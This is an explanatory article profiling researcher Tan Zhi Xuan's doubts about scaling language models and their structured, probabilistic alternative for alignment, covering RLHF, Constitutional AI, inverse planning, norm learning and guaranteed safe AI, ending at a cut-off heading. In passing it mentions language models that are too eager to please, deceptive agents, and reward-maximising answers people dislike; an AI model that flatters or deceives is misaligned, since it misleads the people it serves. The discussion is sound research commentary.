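# Tan Zhi Xuan on large language models and structured probabilistic approaches to AI alignment

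## Tan Zhi Xuan and the two approaches to alignment

Tan Zhi Xuan is a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore (NUS) who studies how machines can work out what people want and help them get it. This field overlaps with AI alignment, the technical effort to make AI systems act reliably in accordance with human values. Much applied alignment work now concerns large language models, which are neural networks trained first to predict text and then to follow instructions or solve problems. Companies have improved these models mainly by scaling, which means adding computing power, data and training to the same general kind of network. Xuan doubts that scaling alone will produce systems that dependably understand and respect people's goals. The systems in Xuan's own research contain explicit, human-readable models of the world and the people in it.

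Xuan grew up in Singapore and earned a bachelor's degree from Yale in 2018. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Beyond Preference Alignment*, a podcast interview from November 2024, they recalled encountering arguments about AI risk as an undergraduate, through a club for effective altruism (a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good). The moral case for making AI risk a top priority did not fully persuade them, but they were drawn to the intellectual problem of how to specify, as a computation, the way people learn values.

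Tan Zhi-Xuan (Tan is the surname) publishes under that name, goes by Xuan, and uses they/them or she/her pronouns, according to their homepage. Xuan finished a doctorate at MIT in 2025, working in the Probabilistic Computing Project and the Computational Cognitive Science lab with Vikash Mansinghka and Josh Tenenbaum as advisers. In their thesis, *Scaling Cooperative Intelligence via Inverse Planning and Probabilistic Programming*, Xuan joins the interests of the two groups by asking how to build machines that model human minds well enough to cooperate with people.

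In August 2025 Xuan started at NUS as a Presidential Young Professor, an assistant professorship, with a joint post at the Institute of High Performance Computing of A*STAR, Singapore's public research agency. They run the Cooperative Intelligence & Systems (CoSI) laboratory. Their NUS Computing staff profile, *TAN Zhi Xuan*, still listed both posts in mid-2026. According to A*STAR's page *Tan Zhi Xuan*, they also contributed to the 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities.

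### How developers align a language model

Training begins with a huge amount of text, much of it from the web. The network predicts how each passage continues, and an algorithm adjusts its internal numbers to make the true continuation more probable. Xuan describes this stage, pretraining, as imitation of people, and thinks imitation has a safety advantage. People writing online don't, on the whole, do things that threaten human survival, so a model that imitates them is less likely to acquire the pathologies of a powerful system pursuing a badly specified goal, though it does pick up a lot of nasty material.

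A pretrained model continues text, but its output isn't necessarily useful or safe. Developers therefore collect human ratings, usually by showing a person two answers and asking which is better. To turn these choices into something a computer can optimize, they need an assumption about how choices relate to quality. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the most common one, called Boltzmann rationality. It makes the probability of a choice c proportional to exp(β × U(c)), where U(c) is the expected value of the choice to the person and β measures how consistently the person picks the better option. If one answer is worth one unit more than the other, the rater picks it half the time when β is 0, about 73 percent of the time when β is 1, and about 95 percent of the time when β is 3.

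Developers fit this formula to many comparisons to get a reward model, a second network that scores answers. They then train the language model to produce answers that score highly, with a penalty for straying far from its pretrained behavior. The penalty matters because the scores only approximate what people want, and a model that maximized them would produce answers that score well but that people don't like. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

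In Constitutional AI, a method introduced by the company Anthropic, the model does much of the rating itself. Developers write down principles, such as that answers should not be toxic. They prompt the model to judge an answer against a principle, criticize it and propose a revision, then train the model on the results. Xuan told The Cognitive Revolution that they had not expected this to work as well as it did, because the model must already have learned from text what complying with a principle looks like. They also saw a limitation in having developers choose the principles in advance, because a system that acts in the world will meet situations the developers did not anticipate.

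### The structured approach

Xuan's example in the interview is a household robot. Some of the standards for it are plain, such as not colliding with people and not breaking fragile things. Engineers could show the robot many rated examples of good and bad behavior. Or they could write a model of the house that represents three-dimensional objects in rooms and defines when a mug is broken and when something is too close to a person. This is a world model, a representation of how a situation works and how actions change it. It is explicit in that people can "understand, verify, and edit" it, as Xuan wrote in a forum comment under the name xuan.

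Once the model exists, the rule against hitting people becomes a condition that software can check. When someone asks for the red mug, the robot translates the request into the formal goal that the red mug is on the kitchen table. Before the robot moves, a planning algorithm tries out sequences of actions inside the model, predicts where each one leads, and rejects any that would bring a moving robot too close to a person.

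A robot in a real house can't be certain what is around it, and a probabilistic program can represent that uncertainty. Such a program makes random choices as it runs, which defines a probability for each possible result. A very small one for the hallway might first choose at random whether somebody is standing there, with a one in five chance that somebody is. It would then choose whether a motion sensor fires, with a chance of nine in ten if somebody is there and one in ten if the hallway is empty. The program can be run forward to generate imaginary hallways, or backward from the fact that the sensor has fired to find the probability that somebody is there. That probability is 0.18 divided by 0.26, or about 69 percent, which gives a robot with a rule against collisions good reason to slow down.

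The hidden fact can also be a person's goal, with the person's actions as the evidence. The program then needs an agent model, which represents how someone with given goals and beliefs chooses what to do. Running this model backward, from actions to goals, is a form of goal inference called inverse planning. Most of Xuan's technical work is about making that calculation fast.

Any guarantee from such a system depends on how well the model matches the house. If the engineers forgot that toddlers hide under blankets, a plan can pass every check and still hurt a child. Xuan accepts that the method suits some products better than others. They think a good enough model of a house is probably within reach, and perhaps also a model of traffic rich enough for a car to learn how people drive in both Vietnam and San Francisco. An assistant that will talk about anything has no formal world model to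 check the rules against, so Xuan and colleagues suggest training it on human judgments of what good assistance is, which is close to what developers already do.

The structured approach can also use language models. *Scaling a Rational Approach to Cooperative Intelligence* (Zhi-Xuan, 2025), a research plan written for the new post, proposes using them as components that interpret ambiguous sentences, while separate algorithms infer the goal and plan the action. This is a neurosymbolic method, meaning that it combines neural networks with explicit symbols or programs. So the two approaches differ mainly in which part of the system should make the decisions and whether anyone can inspect that part.

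### Three separate claims

"Xuan is skeptical of language models" could mean that the models won't become capable enough, that developers won't be able to align them reliably, or that developers are aligning them to the wrong thing. Xuan has defended some version of each claim, but evidence that refutes one might not refute the others.

Xuan's forecasts about AI capability in the 2024 interview were heavily hedged. They guessed that automating 50 to 80 percent of the existing industrial economy was a decade or two away, or more, partly because physical skill is a hard problem that discussions of artificial general intelligence tend to leave out. They thought that AI could already do some copywriting, but did not think language models were on track for the 95 to 99 percent reliability needed in precise office work. These forecasts date from late 2024, and two years of fast progress since then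 bear on them directly. Xuan's research program would still be viable if they were wrong. If large general models did automate science first, Xuan expected people (or the models) to use that ability to build specialized systems that are cheaper and more dependable. Xuan admitted that it was "a bit convenient" to hold a view on which nothing would change what they work on.

A very capable model may still not be reliably aligned. It could discuss ethics better than most people yet follow its principles only 98 times in 100, or only in situations that resemble its training. The interviewer described a method for making AI agents less deceptive by training them to represent themselves and others in similar ways. Xuan replied that a government should not accept this as a safety case, and said they would want a theorem showing that the method leads to the intended behavior. For the same reason,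 Xuan is sympathetic to guaranteed safe AI, a research program that seeks quantitative safety guarantees from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. Xuan's concern about reliability is a much weaker claim than predicting that language models will turn on humanity. Xuan expects messy accidents that "I don't think will kill us", and worries most about militaries putting systems without safety assurances into their chains of command, where these could escalate a conflict faster than people can react.

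Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wrote their 2024 paper to argue that human preferences are the wrong target for alignment. They criticize four assumptions: that people act roughly as if maximizing a utility function, a single number for how good each outcome is; that rational agents, including AI systems, ought to maximize expected utility; that aligning AI with one person means satisfying that person's preferences; and that aligning it with many people means satisfying their preferences in aggregate. They object that a preference is only a ranking of options, which people construct from their reasons and values and revise over time. Sometimes people cannot rank the options at all, as when they must choose between a democracy where they risk poverty and a materially secure country without political freedom. They therefore treat preferences as evidence of what people care about, and propose aligning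 a system with standards suited to its social role, which the people it affects should negotiate. This argument does not depend on what language models can do, because on this view even a flawless system would have the wrong target if it maximized someone's preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues count reinforcement learning from human feedback and constitutional AI as steps in the right direction, since raters in practice judge answers against standards such as helpfulness, and they allow that their own structured proposals "may turn out to be strictly unnecessary". Conversely, one could build explicit, verifiable models of people and still aim to satisfy their preferences.

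### Where Xuan's views are recorded

Xuan's argument about preferences is the best documented, in a long paper in the journal *Philosophical Studies*. Xuan presented an earlier version of its positive proposal in a 2022 talk, "What Should AI Owe To Us?", and posted it on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers. For Xuan's doubts about capability and reliability, readers have to rely more on the 2024 interview, where Xuan spoke without preparation, and the 2025 research plan, a grant proposal that naturally emphasizes the rival method's failings. Forum comments from about 2021 onward explain some of the reasoning. In one, Xuan calls their optimism about symbolic world models a minority view among alignment researchers.

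Secondhand accounts of Xuan's view tend to be blunter than Xuan's own. *From Frustrated Commands to Cooperative Partners* (2025), an NUS Computing publicity feature about Xuan's research, states that language models "don't reason about goals". In the grant proposal, Xuan complains that systems built on the models reason unreliably, especially over long plans and about other minds.

Xuan also posts on X. The source for a thread on "central cognition" is the spoken summary in the interview, where Xuan said that AI companies are trying to automate general reasoning and planning, and that it remains open whether this is one ability or many specialized ones working together. A post about the 2022 talk is known only from a forum comment by Xuan, who mentions that some AI policy people had noticed it.

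## Why Xuan doubts that scaling language models is enough

Xuan had doubts about relying on neural networks before ChatGPT came out. In forum comments from around 2021, Xuan warned alignment researchers not to assume that deep learning, the training of many-layered networks, was popular for the right reasons. AI researchers had followed fashions before, including expert systems (programs built from hand-written rules) in the 1980s and a family of flexible Bayesian models around 2010. At a debate during the 2019 AAAI conference, a major AI meeting, most of the audience voted against continuing to focus mainly on machine learning. Yet most of that year's papers were about machine learning, and someone there joked that people wrote them because those were the papers that got published.

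This history is a reason not to treat a method's popularity as evidence that it works. But a method that worked would also have become popular, so Xuan needed technical arguments to show that deep learning in particular would stop progressing.

### Learning what a promise is

The earliest of these, also from around 2021, is about generalization, or how a system behaves in situations unlike its training. A critic had pointed out that a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes, can express any view of what matters if it scores whole histories of events. Xuan agreed, but argued that a learner still has to find the right function among the many that fit its training examples. Which one it finds depends on its inductive bias, a built-in tendency to prefer some explanations to others.

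Xuan's example was the concept of a promise, which roughly means that whenever someone promises to do something, they eventually do it. Linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, can express this in one line: always (promised → eventually done). A learner without a bias toward such formulas might instead learn that people return borrowed books within a week. That pattern could fit every training example and still be useless for a promise to look after a friend's children in ten years. Xuan concluded that deep reinforcement learning agents, neural networks that learn by trial and error from rewards, were unlikely to learn the concept robustly unless their designers gave them a bias toward logical structure.

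The argument doesn't necessarily apply to language models, which are trained on a vast amount of writing about promises. Text might supply the missing bias, because so much of it consists of people giving reasons and holding each other to their word. Xuan's premise is strongest for a system that learns from rewards alone. For language models, it needs to be tested by checking whether a model that can explain promises also keeps them when it acts.

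In their 2022 talk, Xuan made a related criticism of how OpenAI had made GPT-3, an early large language model, less toxic. OpenAI had used a reward model fitted to human rankings, and Xuan granted that the results improved. But Xuan asked to whom a text is toxic, in what context and for what reasons, and what should happen when a writer wants help scripting a toxic film character. A single score combines all the ways text can be better or worse. A rude but correct answer and a polite but wrong one might both get 0.6, and training would then treat them as equally good.

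Some developers have since used separate scores for helpfulness and harm. Xuan told The Cognitive Revolution in November 2024 that this makes a system easier to audit but isn't a fundamental change, because the developer still adds the scores into one number. Xuan would rather have a theory of what helpfulness is, or of what makes a good teacher, and a system that can reason with it. A single score can still reflect context. A reward model's input includes the request as well as the answer, so it can learn to rate a villain's insults highly when a screenwriter asks for them. But as with promises, although the score can express the distinction, a ranking doesn't include the reason one answer was preferred.

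### Reliability over many steps

In the 2024 interview Xuan put more weight on reliability. If precise office work needs 95 to 99 percent reliability, and language models are not on track to reach it, then the default path of scaling won't produce a dependable remote worker, and developers will need new kinds of hybrid systems. Xuan was unsure whether office work has to be that reliable, and said that a lot depends on this.

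High reliability matters most in long tasks, because errors accumulate. If an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time and can't recover from mistakes, it completes a fifty-step task only about 60 percent of the time. To complete 99 percent of such tasks, it would need to get about 99.98 percent of steps right. Xuan's example was carrying out a whole series of actions in a web browser correctly 99 percent of the time. The calculation underestimates the success rate of an agent that notices its errors and goes back to fix them, so the argument depends partly on how well models check their work.

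By 2025, Xuan had written in the grant proposal that web-browsing agents are unreliable because they lack coherent world models and sound planning. If that is right, some errors should persist despite more training of the same kind, whereas errors should keep declining if the agents are simply undertrained.

### Right answers with bad reasoning

Xuan's most recent evidence comes from a paper by Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026). *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* tested whether reasoning models can recognize bad reasoning. Reasoning models are language models that developers train to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. Xuan is the last of the paper's four authors and supported the work through their NUS professorship grant.

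A model can grade a solution without checking its reasoning by solving the problem itself and comparing answers. To prevent this, Sun and colleagues took math problems with correct solutions and damaged the reasoning but left the answer valid. They removed a fact from the question, shuffled the steps, deleted an essential step, or had a language model write a circular argument that merely asserts the answer. The controls were sound solutions with right answers and faulty solutions with wrong answers. Graders saw six examples, then gave each solution between 0 and 3 points. A grade counted as correct if a flawless solution got 3 or a flawed one got less.

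All nine models solved at least 94.7 percent of the original problems, and they did well on both controls. On the damaged solutions with valid answers, OpenAI's o1 was right 25.2 percent of the time and GPT-5 51.6 percent. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, was right 83.4 percent of the time. The researchers also recruited 195 people in the United States, each of whom solved three problems and graded nine solutions. They solved 80.8 percent of the problems and graded 74.5 percent of the damaged solutions correctly, a much smaller drop than the models had. People spent less time grading than solving, whereas the models wrote more when grading the damaged solutions than when solving problems.

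One circular solution was for a problem about a boy with 60 toy vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. It gave the answer as 20 trucks, citing a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium". GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks, dismissed the jargon as harmless, and credited the student with an equation that the student had not written. This case is less damning than it sounds. The solution does describe 20 as the number that makes 60 when added to its double, so a lenient teacher might have accepted it.

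To test whether the valid answer was causing the errors, Sun and colleagues used four models whose internal workings they could inspect. When a model had accepted a flawed solution, they replaced its internal activity at the answer with the activity that a wrong answer would have produced. This flipped between 52 and 86 percent of verdicts, depending on the model, although the written reasoning stayed the same. The researchers conclude that the models have an answer confirmation bias, and suspect that it comes from training that rewards correct final answers. They did not test this by training models differently.

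The comparison with people is imperfect because the human participants saw only grade-school problems, while the models were also tested on harder competition problems, which they graded less accurately. People were close to chance at noticing a missing step, which suggests that some of the supposed flaws are easy to forgive. Claude Fable 5 also beat the human average, and Sun and colleagues say that some developers may already have found ways to improve this kind of evaluation. The rise from 25 percent for o1 to 83 percent for Claude Fable 5 makes a fixed limit seem unlikely, though it is unclear whether the improvement came from general scaling or a targeted change in training. The study supports Xuan's view that competence is uneven, since a model can be excellent at producing proofs and mediocre at judging them, but it is weaker evidence that this unevenness will last.

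The result also matters for Constitutional AI. If a model that judges moral reasoning also favors conclusions that match its own, training on its judgments would reinforce bad arguments for good conclusions. The experiments cover only mathematics, so nobody has shown that this happens with moral reasoning.

### Assurance

Xuan wanted a theorem before accepting the deception-reducing method that the interviewer described, because nobody has a good enough theory of what representations inside a neural network do. "I just don't know what those things are," Xuan said. This argument for a proof also assumes, though Xuan left it mostly unstated, that a safety case must justify predictions about situations nobody has tested. Good test results don't do that on their own, so without an understanding of the internal representations, something else, such as a proof, has to.

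The interviewer replied that the method is attractive because it needs no such theory. A developer adds a term to the training objective that makes the network's representations of itself and of others more similar, then checks whether the network deceives less. Xuan conceded that a proof might eventually be possible even for this method.

The grading study illustrates Xuan's worry. Sun and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity, to tell sound solutions from flawed ones. They first trained and tested it on solutions that GPT-oss-20B, a small OpenAI model with published weights, had judged correctly. The probe was right about 89 percent of the time on these, but it did worse than chance on flawed solutions that the model had accepted as sound. A developer who had tested the probe only on the first group would have wrongly trusted it on the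 second. Training the probe on the difficult cases as well barely helped. This kind of probe can detect only simple patterns, so a more sophisticated tool might still tell the solutions apart.

None of this shows that a theorem is the right standard. Regulators approve drugs based on trials even when nobody fully understands how the drugs work. A defender of Xuan could answer that developers want AI agents to choose what to do in new situations, which drugs don't do. The demand for evidence beyond testing seems harder to reject than the demand for a proof.

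### Would general models keep their place?

In the 2024 thread on X about central cognition, Xuan makes a different kind of argument, one that grants that scaling might work. Some cognitive scientists use "central cognition" to mean the general reasoning and planning that AI companies want to automate, as distinct from specialized abilities such as seeing, navigating or guessing what somebody else believes. Others think this reasoning and planning comes from many specialized modules working together rather than from a single general ability.

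If the second group is right, engineers could work out what each module does and build it separately. This is why Xuan expected specialized systems to displace general models even if the general ones arrived first. Xuan pointed to the route planners in map applications, which use classic search algorithms and easily outperform human navigators, and to ordinary software that follows explicit rules better than a language model does. The researcher Eric Drexler influenced this view with a report in which he imagined advanced AI as a collection of specialized services.

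The conclusion depends on the question of modules, which Xuan called open. The argument also wouldn't help much during the transition, when people would still be relying on the general models. The interviewer asked what would happen if such systems became very powerful in two or three years. Xuan answered that developers could train or prompt a general model to work out which constraints society would accept for its role. That is a considerable concession, because it makes the safety of the transition depend on the kind of system whose reliability Xuan doubts.

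Xuan also argued in 2024 that some questions will need scientific models however language models develop. Choosing between climate policies, for example, requires predicting their effects, which takes good models of both the climate and society. A language model such as Claude can list the considerations that a reasonable person should weigh, but Xuan did not expect it to be very good at finding the right answer. Where people's costs and benefits are known, a standard algorithm for collective choice would find a good outcome more precisely than Claude could. This argument is persuasive for a language model that answers from memory, but less so for one that can write or run a climate simulation. By Xuan's own account, the necessary models of society are also a long way off, so for now every method faces the same obstacle.

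### What Xuan concedes

Xuan called the success of Constitutional AI "a big update" on how well language models can reason about norms. They thought Claude might help someone through a moral dilemma at least as well as a very thoughtful friend would. Asked about letting Claude decide political questions, Xuan said that on American politics they would defer first to their partner, who follows the subject closely, then to Claude with access to public statements, and then to a random person on the street. They worried that such models are too eager to please to make good political leaders.

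Xuan's other concession is that language models don't seem to fit many classic arguments about AI risk, which imagine a system that maximizes some quantity without limit. One reason is that language models choose words with a good deal of randomness. Xuan also thinks that the penalty for straying from pretrained behavior keeps some of the safety of imitating people, but mentioned work by the researcher Michael Cohen on cases where the penalty is not enough. These points are also less reassuring for reasoning models, which owe much of their skill to rewards for correct answers.

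### The 2024 forecast and what might change it

Xuan finds the term "artificial general intelligence" too vague to forecast, and thinks about sectors of the economy instead. They guessed that automating most existing industry would take a decade or two, or more, to become technically possible, and that regulation and other social obstacles could delay actual use. They thought much of this automation was achievable within the century. They were not convinced that AI would come anywhere close to automating science by 2028. The main forecast would be clearly wrong only if most industry were automated before about 2034, so Xuan's doubts about office work and science are easier to check.

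Another exchange about forecasts took place on X, where Xuan disagreed with the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, according to secondhand accounts that don't give Xuan's reasons. Xuan was probably replying to Steinhardt's essay *What will GPT-2030 look like?* (2023), which predicts the properties of large pretrained systems in 2030. Steinhardt wrote it after GPT-4 had surprised many people with its coding and writing.

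The interviewer asked what would change Xuan's mind, and whether Xuan would favor a pause in AI development if models soon reached top scores on every benchmark. Xuan said they would still advocate speeding up safer kinds of technology. They had expected something like o1 for some time and had deliberately not talked about it widely. o1 fixed some problems of earlier step-by-step prompting, but it was very expensive to run and its costs seemed to rise exponentially. Xuan did not find it obvious that more scale and computing time per answer would be enough for 99 percent reliability.

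Xuan wanted to know how OpenAI planned to solve those problems, but the company had kept its plans private. Depending on what they learned, Xuan might become more or less optimistic. Outsiders would find this hard to check because it depends on OpenAI's methods rather than its results. Xuan also doubted that the models were on track to complete a long series of browser actions correctly 99 times in 100, which anyone can test.

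## Explicit models of the world and of agents as the alternative

Xuan's alternative to asking a language model what somebody wants is to calculate it. Since 2020 Xuan and colleagues have built small systems that do this in mazes, a simulated household and a game with lettered blocks. They do inverse planning with Bayes' rule, a formula for how much evidence should change the probability of a hypothesis. For goals, the rule is:

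P(goal | actions, words) ∝ P(goal) × P(actions | goal) × P(words | goal)

P(goal) is the probability of a goal before the observer has seen anything. The next two terms are the probabilities of the actions and of the words if the person has that goal. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". The observer multiplies the three numbers for each goal, then divides by the total so that the probabilities add up to one. This multiplication is valid only if actions and words are independent given the goal. For example, if someone steps left while saying "I'm stepping left", the action and the words are one piece of evidence, and an observer who counts it twice will be overconfident.

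A person in a corridor has a red gem to the left and a blue gem to the right, and is equally likely to want either one. The person steps left. If the goal were the blue gem, this would waste two steps, one out and one back. Boltzmann rationality, the formula developers use to model human ratings, turns that difference into probabilities. With β at 1, a step left has probability 0.88 if the goal is red and 0.12 if it is blue, so the probability that the goal is red rises from 0.5 to 0.88.

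Then the person asks for a key. Suppose this request has probability 0.2 if they want the red gem and 0.6 if they want the blue one, which is behind a locked door. Multiplying the earlier probabilities by these gives 0.88 × 0.2 = 0.176 for red and 0.12 × 0.6 = 0.072 for blue. Dividing by the total lowers the probability that they want the red gem from 0.88 to 0.71.

An assistant must now choose between helping and asking. If helping with the wrong gem wastes ten steps and asking a question takes two, helping with the red gem would waste 2.9 steps on average, so asking is better. Before the request, helping would have wasted only 1.2 steps on average, so the assistant should have helped without asking. If the assistant chooses wrongly, an engineer can look up which number caused the error.

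### Goals behind failed plans

Inferring people's goals from their actions requires a realistic model of how they act, and people often plan badly. Earlier methods mostly assumed that people act optimally, perhaps with random mistakes. Many also required the observer to work out the best behavior for every possible goal in advance, which is impractical outside simple problems. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models a person as a planner who thinks ahead for a limited time, acts on a partial plan, and then thinks again.

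Their agent model is a probabilistic program that draws a search budget at random, explores possible futures until the budget runs out, and heads for the most promising state it has found. The observer keeps a collection of guesses, each with a goal and a partial plan. After every action, it gives more weight to the guesses that predicted the action and replaces those that did badly. It extends a plan only when the person reaches the end of it, which saves a lot of computation. In a forum comment, Xuan noted that the model separates effort from competence, since a skilled planner may stop searching too early and a poor one may search long enough to succeed.

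In one test, an agent in a maze wanted a blue gem behind two locked doors. Each key worked only once. The agent used its key on the nearer door without first collecting the other keys it needed, and got stuck. The algorithm still inferred that the blue gem was the goal, because the agent had walked past the door to a red gem and used its key on the route to the blue one.

Across ten paths, six of them inefficient or failed, the algorithm's probabilities had a correlation of 0.89 with the average judgments of eight people, compared with 0.51 for a standard method, Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. On a larger set of maze paths, the new algorithm ranked the right gem first 74 percent of the time after observing three quarters of each path. The standard method was at chance, 33 percent, mainly because it had not finished its calculations. When Zhi-Xuan and colleagues gave the standard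 method the observed paths in advance, it reached 80 percent, so the new algorithm's clearest advantage was speed. On paths from five human volunteers, the new algorithm was 79 percent accurate.

An aligned machine shouldn't take someone's failure as evidence that they never wanted to succeed. The researchers also warned that governments and militaries would probably use mature versions of the technology for surveillance.

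### Adding a language model

People usually explain what they want in words, and hand-written rules cover only a small part of how people talk. In *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024) used a language model for this part of the problem. Their system, CLIPS, assumes that a person makes a joint plan for themselves and the assistant, then mentions a few important steps. For each possible goal, a planner works out the joint plan, and the program turns some of its steps into formal commands, such as handing over a particular blue key. The language model estimates how likely a person would be to express that command in the words they used. CLIPS then uses Bayes' rule to combine this estimate with the planner's estimate for the person's actions and infer the person's goal.

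CLIPS updates its probabilities using only the human's actions, because if it also took its own inaction as evidence about the joint plan, it might infer that the human had chosen a goal that required no help. It then takes the action with the lowest expected cost across the goals that remain plausible. In one problem, a player asked for a red door to be unlocked. There were two, and CLIPS chose the one that led to both the blue and the green gem.

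The researchers wrote 30 problems set in a maze with four gems and 25 in a simulated household. In one household problem, a person sets out three plates and asks for "the forks and knives", and the assistant must infer that it needs three of each. For the maze problems, 100 people judged what the player wanted and how to help. The baselines were CLIPS without the words, CLIPS without the actions, a system that followed instructions literally, and GPT-4V, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepts images, among others. In the table, precision is the share of chosen forms of help that were correct, and recall is the share of correct forms of help that were chosen.

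| Maze results | Probability given to the true goal | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Human raters | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Literal instructions (better version) | not applicable | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.37 |

In the household setting, CLIPS assigned the true goal a probability of 0.63, compared with 0.37 from words alone and 0.25 from actions alone. This is good evidence that combining words and actions helps. CLIPS could use language models much weaker than GPT-4V because it needed them for so little.

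The comparison with GPT-4V is less informative. CLIPS started with an exact symbolic map and the rules of the maze, whereas GPT-4V received written instructions and a picture of the last moment, with no worked examples. GPT-4V may have failed because it misread the picture. It is also an old model, so the result is weak evidence about the language models of late 2026. People supplied the comparison judgments, but the player CLIPS helped was simulated. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues left clarifying questions to future work, so CLIPS could act cautiously but couldn't ask which door the player meant.

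### Learning a group's rules

An assistant that serves one person's goals can still harm others, so Xuan also wants AI systems to learn the norms of the people around them. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) tests this in a simulation where agents collect apples. Apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and more slowly as a river gets dirty. Cleaning the river takes effort from the agent that does it but benefits everybody.

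Three experienced agents followed five rules, including one that required the designated cleaner to clean the river when it was over 30 percent dirty. A newcomer watched them and considered 68 candidate rules, each with a starting probability of 5 percent. It assumed that the others pursued their own interests within shared rules. When an agent passed up an easy apple, the newcomer raised the probability of a rule against taking apples from somebody else's land, because a selfish agent without that rule would probably have taken the apple. The newcomer obeyed any rule whose probability reached 95 percent.

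Within 300 steps the newcomer had learned 83 percent of the rules in force, whereas earlier methods that learned norms by trial and error needed millions of steps. But only 32 percent of the rules it adopted were in force. Some of the others were near-duplicates of real rules, such as cleaning the river at 35 percent dirt as well as at 30. Others were mistakes. For example, the newcomer concluded that moving was forbidden when the river was more than 55 percent dirty, because the cleaner never let it get that dirty. It also tended to miss a farmer's duty to pay the cleaner, since the farmer had to chase the cleaner to do it and often failed. Unlike the 2020 planner, which could recognize a failed attempt to reach a gem, this learner had no way to recognize a failed attempt to follow a rule.

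When Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan started a group of agents with no established rules, the agents copied each other's experiments and converged on shared rules. Many of these were useless, such as a ban on moving while facing east. Xuan told The Cognitive Revolution that nothing guarantees that agents will converge on good norms, and that people can sustain an oppressive norm because each wrongly believes the others support it. An AI system would also have to reason about whether a norm makes people better off, which Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's system does not do.

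Xuan sketched a way to extend the method beyond a fixed list of rules. A language model would propose rules in ordinary language that might explain people's observed behavior, and the system would then reweight them by how well they predict that behavior. The difficulty is deciding what counts as breaking a rule. A program checks this exactly in the simulation, but the extended method would have to use a language model's probability of answering "yes" as an estimate. Xuan, who had little wish to do research on language models, added that this was "not what I would do".

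### When the right answer is not on the list

Suppose the person in the corridor wants a green gem, which lies to the left beyond the red one and which the programmers forgot to list. After three steps left, the assistant gives red a probability above 99 percent. The person then walks past the red gem. Both listed gems are now to the right, so each further step left has the same low probability, 0.12, under either goal. The 0.12 cancels out when the assistant divides by the total, so red stays above 99 percent however far left the person walks.

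A programmer could add a catch-all goal, "something else", under which steps left and right are equally likely. If this goal starts with a probability of 1 percent, it becomes more probable than the red gem on the fourth step past the gem. The assistant would then have reason to stop helping with the red gem, but the green gem still wouldn't be on its list of possible goals. This problem didn't arise in the maze and household experiments because the true goal was always on the list.

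To find new goals, a system must be able to generate candidates. Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, studied this with a game in which people watch someone stack lettered blocks and guess the word. Depending on the blocks, between 145 and 807 English words were possible. In their system, a fast component suggests words from the letters stacked so far, and an inverse planner checks them. If somebody puts I on top of N and K, the word "pink" comes to mind. If they then put T on the P, "pink" becomes unlikely, because a sensible person would not bury a letter they were about to use. The system weights each suggestion by how well it explains the actions, divided by how readily the fast component suggests it, so that easy guesses get no unfair advantage.

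The researchers compared the system with 100 people. When it held only two guesses at a time, its overlap with the distribution of human guesses was 0.35, where 1 would be a perfect match. The exhaustive method, which checked every word, scored 0.31, and suggestion without planning scored 0.30. Two halves of the human group had an overlap of 0.44 with each other. These differences are small, and it is more useful for engineering that the system was about as accurate as the exhaustive method with far less computation.

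The fast component was a simple table of letter statistics. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention neural networks as another option, and propose that future work extract suggestions for other settings from language models. This is a natural division of labor, but the planner can only choose among options the network generates, so it can't choose a green gem if the network never generates one.

A missing part of the world model is harder to fix than a missing goal. Xuan said in the interview that the "bigger scalability bottleneck" of the norm-learning method was its need for an explicit formal model of the world. The blocks game needs one too, since the planner has to predict what happens when a block moves. A system as open-ended as a general assistant would need a far larger model, and a person or a program would have to write it.

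### Guaranteed safe AI

The position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) discusses how to get such models. Xuan wrote it with 16 co-authors, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The approach it describes has three parts. A world model predicts the effects of the AI system's output and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. A safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces either a proof that the system meets the specification within the world model or an upper limit on the probability that it won't. The AI system itself can still be a neural network that nobody understands, provided that the verifier can check it or each of its outputs.

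Engineers already write such world models by hand for some aircraft controllers. For more complex settings, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having language models write probabilistic programs for human experts to audit. Xuan wants proof before accepting a safety case, but language models could do much of the work leading to that proof.

One objection is that the world is too complex to model accurately. The paper replies that a guarantee can include the model's own uncertainty. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a plan that is provably safe for n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. But with a one in 1,000 chance of error per step, the guaranteed probability of safety over 1,000 steps is only 37 percent. Xuan's argument that small errors ruin long tasks applies to world models as much as to web-browsing agents.

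Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system capable of carrying out dangerous plans would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. That seems right, but the accurate model might be inside a neural network, where nobody can audit it. Their better argument is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least lets people see and challenge those assumptions.

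Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behavior that is both readable and highly accurate. They suggest specifying a set of things a person might do and proving that the system is safe for each. A robot could then be safe around a toddler without predicting where the toddler will run. But inverse planning needs a model that narrows down what a person with a given goal would do. If a person who wants the red gem might do anything, a step to the left is no evidence about what they want. The model that supports the strongest guarantee may therefore be too loose for inferring anyone's goals, and a helpful robot would probably need both kinds of model.

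### Can people read a large model?

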